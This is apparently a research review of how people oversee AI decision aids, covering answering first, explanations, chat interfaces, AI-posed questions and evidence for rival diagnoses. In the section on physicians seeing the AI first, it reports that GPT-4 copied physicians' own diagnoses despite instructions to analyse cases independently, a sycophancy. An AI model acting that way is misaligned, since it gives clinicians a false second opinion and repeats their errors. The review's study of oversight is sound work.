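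The benefit also depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The two groups' gains were closer on the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, at 21 points for people high in the trait and 17 for people low in it.

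### Later tests of answering first

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's recommendation, without combining it with other measures. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

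One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, then gave a final answer after seeing it. Another group saw the recommendation first, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise their answer. A third group had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading.

| Recommendation | Outcome | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Right plan and reason | 53.5% | 37.3% |
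| Misleading | Copied the AI's plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Sound | Right plan and reason | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the recommendations were misleading, trainees who saw them first did worse than those without AI, while trainees who answered first did about as well as those without it. Rereading the scenario after seeing the recommendation evidently did not undo its influence. When the recommendations were sound, the two AI groups did not differ significantly, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that answering first made performance moderately worse. The findings are also limited because an expert panel's judgement defined the right answers, and real advice would rarely be misleading half the time.

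Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The difficulty of the task may be one reason, since a first answer gives little protection to people who know they have no good grounds for it.

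### Whether doctors should see the AI first

Answering first has less support from medical trials that varied when people saw the AI's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. The physicians worked on written cases based on real patients, and graders scored their diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then compare its answer with the physician's and criticise both.

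Physicians who saw the AI's judgement first scored 85%. Those who recorded their own judgement first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's judgement first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, when only the final diagnosis and next steps were counted.

This result provides little evidence about automation bias, because the trial measured the overall quality of the answers and did not separate the cases where the AI was wrong. The AI's average score was at least as high as that of the physicians who used it, so following it usually helped. When physicians consulted the AI second, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

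The trial also showed a problem with asking the user first. The physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied those answers, despite an instruction to analyse the case first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who made a mistake could receive a second opinion that repeated it. The remedy is to have the AI commit to an answer before it receives the physician's.

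Other evidence on whether people should judge before or after seeing the AI's answer is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Everett and colleagues cite it as evidence of anchoring (staying too close to the first answer one sees), but it also suggests that AI may help most when it disrupts people's thinking least. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. However, a sequence in which the AI passes a case to a clinician differs from one in which the clinician answers first. In Pesapane's Milan study, radiologists deferred to the AI's wrong grades at similar rates in both orders.

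### The skin-diagnosis study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared both the order of advice and the type of explanation. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether images showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole, with advice from an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

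The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's prediction.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong. The explanation would therefore raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time, even though it makes lay people worse at catching the AI's errors.

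To test whether order mattered, the researchers had half of the participants answer alone and then again with the AI. The other half answered with the AI first and then again without it on the screen. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, but starting with the AI increased the share of "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after the researchers controlled for other differences. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points.

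Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports more firmly that people who see an explanation first tend to become more deferential. The study's results point that way, but its measure of deference is crude. Each lay participant saw only two wrong AI predictions, and anyone who would have made the same two mistakes without the AI also counted as deferential. This may partly explain why the lay people counted as deferential were less accurate than the others before seeing the AI (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

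The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from an image. The bare prediction improved their accuracy most, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the written explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also notes that this difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for the written explanation to a 4.4-point advantage. Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence more closely to their accuracy.

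Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu, the lead author, suggests in Zewe's article that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's prediction against their training. That would support recording a judgement before seeing the AI's, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could not lower it much. The results are therefore weak evidence that clinicians resist wrong advice.

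### More confidence without more accuracy

People who have recorded an answer may still respond badly to an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 participants solve visual puzzles in three stages, to separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could revise their answer after each stage.

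| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. If overseers respond the same way, feeling more confident after reading an explanation is weak evidence that they have checked the output.

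When the AI disagreed with participants' first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's. Sticking with a first answer helps when the AI is wrong, but it can also mean rejecting correct advice. Although participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, their final accuracy was about 49%.

Explanations did better in a separate experiment on logic questions from a US law school admission test, in which the 80 participants did not have to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Written explanations from a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. The type of task therefore matters, but even with the best explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the errors.

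### The chance of catching a wrong output

A simple calculation shows what a first answer can contribute. It is an illustration, not a result from any of these experiments. When the AI is wrong:

Chance of catching the error = d × h + (1 − d) × s

Here d is the chance that the overseer's independent answer differs from the AI's wrong output, and h is the chance that the overseer then holds to the objection. In the last term, s is the chance that an overseer who initially agrees with the AI notices the error anyway. The overseer catches an error by rejecting the wrong output, even without knowing the right answer, so the result is 1 minus the over-reliance rate.

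*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to estimate d and h for one task. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 images alone, then did so again three months later with an AI's answers but no explanations. The AI got the main diagnosis wrong on five images, so there were 65 readings in which a doctor saw a wrong answer.

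The doctors' initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. Sixteen of the adopted diagnoses were wrong. In 33 of the rejections, the doctors reached the right diagnosis, so the AI was wrong in those cases too. The doctors had therefore initially disagreed with at least 49 of the 65 wrong outputs, so d is at least 75%. They rejected at least 33 of those 49, so h is at least 67%.

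The second set of numbers in the table is invented. It describes an overseer who is just as firm but makes many of the same mistakes as the AI. The value of s is a guess in both columns.

| | Ear doctors | Overseer who shares most of the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| d (differs from the wrong output) | 75% | 30% |
| h (holds to the objection) | 67% | 67% |
| s (notices despite agreeing) | 5% | 5% |
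| Chance of catching the error | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| The same if h rises to 90% | 68.8% | 30.5% |

Making overseers firmer adds 17 points in the first column and 7 in the second. Even if the second overseer never gave way, they would catch only about a third of the errors. Before an organisation invests in making its overseers firmer, it should therefore find out how often they make the same mistakes as its AI.

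Recording an answer first mainly keeps d from falling, because people who see the AI's answer first may never form a different one. It may also raise h by giving people a recorded position to defend. An explanation that argues against that position, as in the exercise experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, may lower h.

However, it would be a mistake for overseers to hold to every objection. The AI was right in about nine in ten of the cases where the ear doctors disagreed with it. The doctors did distinguish good advice from bad, adopting the AI's diagnosis in at least 84% of the disagreements where it was right and at most 33% of those where it was wrong. But as an AI becomes more accurate, a disagreement is more likely to mean that the overseer is wrong, which gives overseers good reason to doubt their objections.

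These estimates rest on five images that the AI got wrong, and the doctors may not have remembered their first diagnosis after three months. The doctors were also inconsistent. In 33 readings, a doctor who had first agreed with the AI on the right diagnosis later gave a wrong one, even though the AI still showed the right one. Some of the apparent objections to the AI's wrong diagnoses may also have been accidental.

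### Errors that the overseer and the AI share

When the overseer and the AI make the same mistake, comparing their answers doesn't reveal it, and only the last term of the calculation can help. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions with AI advice, and identified three routes to overriding it: having a strong view of the answer that conflicted with the AI's, noticing something in the explanation that discredited the prediction, and knowing a limitation of the AI that made it unreliable in that case. The second or third could make people doubt an answer they had initially shared with the AI.

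But people may not open an explanation when they agree with the AI. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 clinicians who had tried a mock-up of software that estimates the risk of HIV treatment failing. One said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but doubted they would look if the AI's rating matched their own feeling.

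This is only one clinician's prediction about their own behaviour, but it describes a sensible way to save time. However, a clinician who works this way won't open the explanation when they and the AI have both underestimated a patient's risk. Making explanations available on request therefore does little to catch shared errors, even if the explanation would have revealed them.

How often people and AI make the same errors depends on where the errors come from. In the meal experiment, people without AI chose the right ingredient on 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong. In the exercise experiment, where the simulated AI made typical human mistakes, the figure was only 29%. An AI that learns from human decisions may also learn such mistakes. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that people tended to do better than the AI on skin images with atypical features, so a human check is more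 useful for those images.

Recording a judgement first can expose some omission errors. A radiologist who has marked a suspicious area before seeing the AI's output will notice if the AI leaves it unmarked. To find tumours that both the radiologist and the AI missed, a hospital would have to check a random sample of the scans they agreed on, using later test results or a second radiologist who had seen neither answer.

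Overseers are also less likely to share the AI's errors if they use information that the AI lacks. The HIV clinicians said they considered a patient's housing, finances and family support when judging risk, and wanted the software to use such factors too. This would probably improve the software's predictions, but it would also make the clinicians' judgement less independent of those predictions.

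## Questions the user asks the AI, and questions the AI asks the user

Overseers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's will notice when the two disagree, but they still have to work out which is wrong. They can question the AI about its output, or software can question them about the decision they are about to make. In experiments, people who could question an AI caught no more of its mistakes than people given ordinary explanations, and sometimes fewer. There are better reasons to expect questions from the software to help, but the main experiment on them used an AI that never made mistakes, so it couldn't test whether they help people catch any.

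### How a chat interface answers a question

A conversational explanation is one that a user asks for in a chat. The software has to identify the kind of question, choose a method that can answer it, run that method on the AI model, and make the result readable. The loan experiment by He and colleagues, which found that chat made people more likely to abandon right answers, used five kinds of question. Its model based predictions on 11 features of an applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history.

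| Question | What the software does |
|---|---|
| How does this feature affect creditworthiness in general? | Varies the feature and plots the model's predictions |
| Which features mattered most to this prediction? | Scores how far each feature supported or opposed it |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction? | Searches for that change |
| What would the model predict for a different applicant? | Runs the model on a profile the user has edited |
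| Which steps led to this prediction? | Traces a path through a decision tree |

SHAP, the method behind the second question, assigns each feature a share of the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose the model gives applicants a 60% chance of being creditworthy on average, but gives this one 35%. A missing credit history might lower the prediction by 30 percentage points, and a good income might raise it by 5.

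In the scripted version of the chat, users picked a topic and then a question from buttons and menus. In another version, they could type anything, and GPT-4 chose the method and wrote up the result. If a user typed "What would get this person approved?", GPT-4 would need to choose the method that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The search might find that having a credit history would be enough, and GPT-4 would then write that in a sentence. A language model can introduce new errors by choosing a method that answers a different question or by adding a reason that the method did not find.

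All five questions are about the model, so even accurate answers do not show whether the applicant would repay the loan.

### Interactive explanations before chatbots

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) had already tested interaction without conversation in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They used three prediction tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. Participants judged whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions matched a short biography. Some saw the AI's prediction with the important features highlighted in colour. Others could also change the defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from the biography, and see how the prediction changed.

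The interactive version did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions in any of the three tasks. In the pretrial task, people who had it throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, although not significantly more than those with static explanations. In both tasks about defendants, participants still rated the AI's help as more useful when it was interactive.

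Some groups used explanations only in training, then made decisions without seeing the AI's predictions. They often agreed with fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who could see the predictions. Seeing the AI's prediction seems to have influenced people more than the form of the explanation shown with it.

A pilot study with 15 people suggests why the interactive tool helped so little. Some participants ignored it, while others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Users need to suspect something about the model before they can use the sliders to test it.

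People's suspicions can also be wrong. One participant rejected a prediction because the AI associated drug offences with breaking the terms of release, which the participant considered too minor an offence to matter. In the main experiment, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age as important to their pretrial decisions, and race and sex as important to their reoffending decisions. Liu and colleagues think interaction may have reinforced existing biases. But race was one of the three features most closely related to the outcome in the reoffending data, so paying attention to it was not always a statistical mistake.

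### The loan experiment

He et al. tested whether explaining an AI's advice through conversation would work better. They compared advice alone with four ways of explaining it. The first was a dashboard with five explanation methods under separate tabs, and the second was a scripted chat that offered the same methods as questions users could ask. The third, also a scripted chat, referred to the three features that users said had most influenced their first decision and showed how those features figured in the AI's prediction. The fourth was a chat powered by GPT-4.

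The table gives each group's average accuracy, its RAIR (how often people switched to the AI's right answers) and its RSR (how often they kept their own right answers when the AI was wrong).

| Group | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 minutes |
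| Scripted chat using the user's reasons | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation significantly reduced RSR. Most of the drop was already present with the dashboard, which had no conversation. RSR was slightly lower with the scripted chats than with the dashboard, but the differences were not significant. With the GPT-4 chat, it was significantly lower than with the dashboard. Users of the GPT-4 chat kept about one in nine of their right answers, and their RAIR was not significantly better than with advice alone.

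Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this result. Participants with a chat interface had to look at two kinds of explanation before they could finish the conversation, and the GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group with advice alone. The 61 people in the GPT-4 group sent 1,946 messages, about three per application. Around 40% of these were questions the interface had suggested. Some of the others asked for the chatbot's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which hands the decision back to the AI.

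The chat that used people's own reasons came closest to letting them compare the AI's output with their own judgement, yet it protected them no better than the ordinary chat. It showed users how the features they cared about affected the model's prediction, so the comparison used the model as the standard. A user who had relied on income and learned that the model gave it little weight could conclude that either they or the model had missed something. The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had the same weakness.

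Accepting every AI recommendation in this task would have given a score of 70%, higher than any group's average and higher than the score of about 60% that 20 people achieved without AI in a pilot study. But an organisation that wants the AI's decision every time does not need an overseer. The explanations did not help people identify the three applications on which the AI was wrong, as they should have.

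Those three applications were a hard test, because the model was highly confident about two of them. They also make the RSR figures imprecise, and the average levels are hard to interpret. For example, people with advice alone switched to the AI's answer in 31% of their initial disagreements, but the averages in the table imply rates of 35% when the AI was right and 43% when it was wrong. This can happen because the researchers calculated rates for each person and then averaged them, and many people had few cases of one kind. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the levels.

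The GPT-4 result needs the most caution, because the chatbot's fluency may not have been the only thing that changed. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan, so some of the difference could come from who took part. The group also saw different explanations. They used the charts of a feature's general effect 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 times in the ordinary scripted chat, which listed its options in a fixed order.

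### Feeling that one understands

He and colleagues suggest that explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Someone who has seen a chart of the model's reasons may think they know how it works, overestimate its ability and stop looking for mistakes. Fluent prose could strengthen the illusion by making the reasons sound more plausible.

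Some of the results fit this account. Participants with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than participants with advice alone did, but they kept far fewer of their right answers. Among participants with explanations, those who found the explanations more useful tended to have a lower RSR (r = −0.30).

However, the experiment did not measure the illusion itself. To do that, the researchers could have asked people to rate how well they understood the model, then to predict its output for new applicants. High ratings with poor predictions would have shown that people overestimated their understanding.

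The researchers also had a more objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features that participants said had influenced them most with the model's own ranking. People whose features matched the ranking better were more accurate overall (r = 0.33), but they too had a lower RSR (r = −0.30). This suggests that false understanding was not the whole problem. However, the measure may have captured how far people had adopted the model's reasons, rather than how well they understood them. People who reason like the model will also tend to make its mistakes.

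Another, simpler explanation is that the software gave people reasons for only one side. It explained the AI's prediction in five ways but never gave reasons for the user's answer. One-sided reasons can persuade even people who know how little they understand.

If overconfidence is the problem, an organisation could quiz overseers on how the model behaves and show them where they are wrong. This would make little difference if the problem is one-sided evidence, because an overseer could pass the quiz and still have no reason to prefer their own answer.

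### Users who did better than a flawed model

People can improve on an AI's predictions when its mistakes conflict with common knowledge. In a pilot study by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 42 people predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in an hour. The researchers had trained the AI on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

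Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They saw the model's prediction and charts of how each feature affected it, and after answering they saw the true number. One group could question a chatbot based on a language model, while the other had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Both groups then predicted new cases without this help.

| | Model | Chatbot group | Written answers group |
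|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 120.6 | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions right about how the model worked | not applicable | 50% | 47% |
| Questions right about where it went wrong | not applicable | 34% | 31% |

Both groups made significantly smaller errors than the model, but no difference between the two groups was significant. Guessing would have scored 20% on the questions about how the model worked and 17% on those about where it went wrong, so participants had learned something about the model.

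Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but 42 people are too few to support that expectation. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better with the chatbot to about 15 worse. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals on average, so the chatbot could still help or hurt their performance by a meaningful amount.

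The pilot also had no group without assistance, so the chatbot and the written answers may not have contributed to the improvement on the model. Participants knew from the start that the model was imperfect, and they had seen it fail on half of the practice cases. In the process-control experiment by Bahner and colleagues, seeing an aid fail in training made people check it more. Common sense about cycling in the wind would have helped too. It is less useful for judging loan applicants, which may be one reason why participants in the loan experiment were so easily persuaded.

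### Turning an explanation into a question

An AI can also ask the user questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some participants had no help, some saw an AI's explanation, and others saw the relevant information worded as a question. Those who saw questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than either other group.

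The taxonomy paper by Fischer and colleagues gives a medical example of the rewording. The explanation "The patient has the flu because of a headache" becomes a question about whether it follows from a headache that a patient has the flu. The explanation assumes that the patient has the flu, as Bromberger's account of why-questions would predict. To answer the question, the reader must decide whether the headache is a good enough reason to believe that, which is much closer to an overseer's job.

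The experiment did not test over-reliance, because its AI was always correct. Its questions therefore always led people to a real issue. If an AI has misjudged a case, its question may lead the user to something irrelevant or raise doubt about a sound conclusion. Catching more flawed statements also doesn't by itself show better judgement, since people who become suspicious of every statement will do the same.

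Logical validity is also easier to check than most of what overseers have to judge. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the premises are false. "Every mass with an irregular edge is cancer, and this mass has an irregular edge, so it is cancer" is valid, but the first premise is false because a scar can also have an irregular edge. Participants in a validity task can judge the argument from its text alone, while a radiologist would have to know about scars and find out whether this patient has one.

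Questions might also encourage people to look for such information. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a project page citing 210 participants, reports that questions also increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources. It does not report whether they would have done so. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique to designers as a possible way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them with a system's users.

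Any benefit may also be short-lived. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed people over several weeks and found that talking to an AI made them less likely to believe misinformation at the time but built no lasting skill in recognising it. They warn that such help may even weaken people's own ability in the long run. If so, an organisation could not rely on a period of AI dialogue to train its overseers to work without it.

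### Ten things to ask a decision-maker about

Danry's questions covered only whether a conclusion followed from a reason. Fischer and colleagues wanted a wider range of questions for their "reflection machine", a program that questions people about a decision instead of recommending one. They combined Socratic questions, which teachers use to probe students' reasoning, with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly ask about AI systems.

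Designers normally use that bank to find an explanation method that answers a user's question. Fischer and colleagues reversed this and used the explanation to write a question for the user. If a method shows that age contributed most to a recommendation, the software can ask whether age is relevant for this patient. If two methods identify different features as most important, it can ask the clinician to compare the two features.

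The resulting taxonomy has ten types of question. The examples below concern a patient for whom the software recommends back surgery. Some adapt the researchers' examples. The other examples and the column on where to find an answer are invented.

| Subject | Example | Where to find an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | When was the earlier operation, and where on the spine? | Medical records |
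| Relevance of the data | Does the patient's age matter here? | Clinical knowledge |
| Training data | Did it include enough patients like this one? | The developer's documentation |
| Link between data and recommendation | Do these symptoms justify surgery? | Clinical knowledge |
| Alternatives | Could a treatment without surgery work? | Clinical knowledge and further tests |
| The user's assumptions | Does the prediction change your first judgement, and why? | The clinician |
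| Preferences | Would the patient accept a long hospital stay? | The patient |
| Consequences | What happens if the surgery fails? | Clinical knowledge |
| Possible changes | Could the patient become more optimistic about recovery first? | The patient |
| The model's behaviour | Would the recommendation change if the patient were over 50? | The software |

Only the last of these needs an answer from the software, whereas in the loan experiment the software answered all five standard questions. This difference matters for the question about training data, for example. Fischer and colleagues note that most data on heart disease come from men, so systems trained on them often misdiagnose women. An explanation of one woman's diagnosis might look reasonable without mentioning that gap in the data.

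An orthopaedic surgeon and a researcher in the field thought the questions could help doctors re-examine their assumptions, especially after a run of similar patients. The taxonomy paper did not test this, and it warns that questions can also steer people towards a bad decision. For example, "Is this patient too old for surgery?" draws attention to age and hints at the answer.

### Six specialists and a prototype

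Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, describe a working prototype based on software that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain. It shows the predicted success of three treatments, along with five questions. One question is whether age is relevant, given that the patient is 47, close to the system's threshold of 50. Others are about the date and location of an earlier operation, how confident the clinician is, and whether the prediction has changed their first judgement.

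The software generates the remaining question by calculating its predictions for every combination of patient details and searching for a small change with a large effect. In one case, surgery's predicted effectiveness would rise from 23.40% to 46.32% if the patient expected to recover, so the program asked whether the patient's expectation could change. A counterfactual explanation would report the same figures, but the question also prompts the clinician to consider trying to change that expectation, perhaps before deciding on surgery.

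Six spine specialists tried the prototype and generally doubted that its questions would help them reflect. They already routinely considered earlier operations, and thought the patient's age was less important. But they saw some value in the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, and as a way for novices to learn how the software works. For instance, the software considers earlier operations but not how long ago they took place, so an operation from 20 years ago could greatly affect its prediction even if a specialist would consider it negligible.

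Six opinions cannot show whether the questions would reduce over-reliance, and people's opinions of decision aids have been a poor guide to how well the aids work. In the loan experiment, participants who found explanations useful tended to keep fewer right answers. In the meal experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people did better with designs they liked less. Specialists may also underestimate how often they forget a routine check.

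Still, the specialists' main objection is a good one, because a question about something the clinician has already considered takes time and cannot change the decision. They thought a useful question should fit the case, raise something outside their standard reasoning, come at the right moment, and not take too much effort to answer and act on. It is difficult to meet all of these conditions because the software would need to know what the clinician has already considered. Recording the clinician's first judgement and the reasons for it could supply some of that information.

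Fixed questions also become easy to ignore with repetition, and a language model could vary them. Fischer and colleagues advised against this in their taxonomy paper because the questions might be irrelevant or unreliable. In later work they tried it, giving a language model the prediction and a list of features for and against it. One question it generated was why the clinician would prioritise treatment without surgery despite concerns such as the patient's expected recovery. But a few of the questions mentioned variables that were not in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician might waste time looking for a test result that had no bearing on the prediction.

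Fischer and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge such tools by how people reach their decisions, and propose a questionnaire on whether the tool helped users compare options and notice their own assumptions. This would capture benefits that counting right answers can miss. But relying on the questionnaire alone is risky, because the loan experiment shows that people can report understanding more while catching fewer errors. A log of which records users opened and which alternatives they wrote down would be less likely to make poor oversight look good.

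### Who asks, who answers and who can check

Overseers who choose their own questions can pursue doubts that no designer anticipated. But they will mostly ask about what they already doubt, so a chat interface is least likely to help with omission errors and mistakes they share with the AI.

Software can question an overseer who has no doubts, but only if its designers or its data provide the question. One of the medical experts told Fischer and colleagues that it is difficult to derive questions about information that the dataset does not contain. Software that has missed a tumour will not generate a question about that part of the breast. A fixed prompt to inspect the areas where radiologists most often miss cancers could still lead someone to find the tumour, because the prompt does not depend on what the software detected.

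Who answers a question matters more than who asks it. If a radiologist asks the software to confirm its reading of a mass, the software may only repeat its error. When the software asks whether the edge of the mass is irregular, the radiologist has to look, and the answer is separate evidence as long as the software has not already displayed its own. A user who cannot judge the edge would have to guess or ask the software.

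Answers from the software can still be useful if they lead to something the overseer can check elsewhere. "Which patient records did you use?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because a radiologist can compare the answer with the hospital's files and discover, for example, that the software had no record of earlier surgery. Similarly, an engineer who asks a model whether its code can handle an empty file should then run the code on one.

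An experiment could test these ideas by giving everyone the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and varying only what comes with it. One group would see the advice alone, a second would also see an explanation, a third could question the AI, and a fourth would have to answer questions using a source outside the AI, such as a patient's records. The over-reliance rate would show whether answering questions helps people catch errors, and RAIR would show whether it also makes them reject good advice. Neither Danry's experiment, in which the AI was never wrong, nor the interviews with spine specialists could measure this.

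## Showing the case for each rival answer

In the loan experiment, the software gave reasons only for the AI's prediction. A tool could instead show the evidence for and against every plausible answer and leave the choice to the user. In the best test of this idea, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the software didn't recommend an answer, and evidence about the rival answers helped them keep using the software when it was right. A ranked list of rival answers did much worse in a trial with radiologists, who usually followed the first item even when it was wrong.

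### One diagnosis under two systems

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) calls this approach evaluative AI. He imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you evidence for and against it, and never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. This is weak support for Prudence, since people often do no better with the decision aids they prefer.

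Miller's main example is a tool that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Suppose a patient has a lesion on their back. A recommending system displays "basal cell carcinoma", a common skin cancer that rarely spreads, and lists the features that fit this diagnosis, which are the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding. A doctor who suspects melanoma, a more dangerous cancer, can ask why the software chose basal cell carcinoma instead, but the answer will be another argument for basal cell carcinoma. The doctor can accept or reject the recommendation, but gets no help judging how strong the case for melanoma is.

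Under evaluative AI, the software highlights three of the seven categories as worth considering, without indicating which is most likely. They are melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun damage that can become cancerous). The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees the same four signs in its favour, but also three signs against it: the lesion is asymmetric, it itches, and its colour has changed recently. Asymmetry and a recent change of colour are warning signs of melanoma, so the doctor next looks at the evidence for and against melanoma, then makes the diagnosis.

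Miller based this design on research into how experts decide, which found that they tend to pick out a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind did little better. Trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A system that recommends an answer seldom provides evidence against it. Cognitive forcing doesn't solve this problem, because the software still justifies only one answer, even if after a delay.

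Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort to use than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for important decisions that are rare enough to leave time for exploring the options, which would exclude much routine screening. The initial filter could also lead to omission errors. If the lesion belongs to one of the four categories that the software did not highlight, the doctor may never look at the evidence for that category.

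### Calculating the evidence for every option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis and one feature of the case:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

The weight is the log of the factor by which the feature changes the odds of the hypothesis. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. The table shows the weights for the earlier invented example about irregular edges.

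| Hypothesis | Odds before | Odds given an irregular edge | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 4 | 20:80 | 70:30 | +2.2 |
| Category 2 | 60:40 | 10:90 | −2.6 |
| Any other category | 20:80 | 20:80 | 0 |

An irregular edge is therefore evidence for a 4 and against a 2, but it does not affect the odds that the finding belongs in another category. The software repeats the calculation for each feature and displays the weights under each option. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method to images of skin lesions, so users can see evidence for and against several diagnoses.

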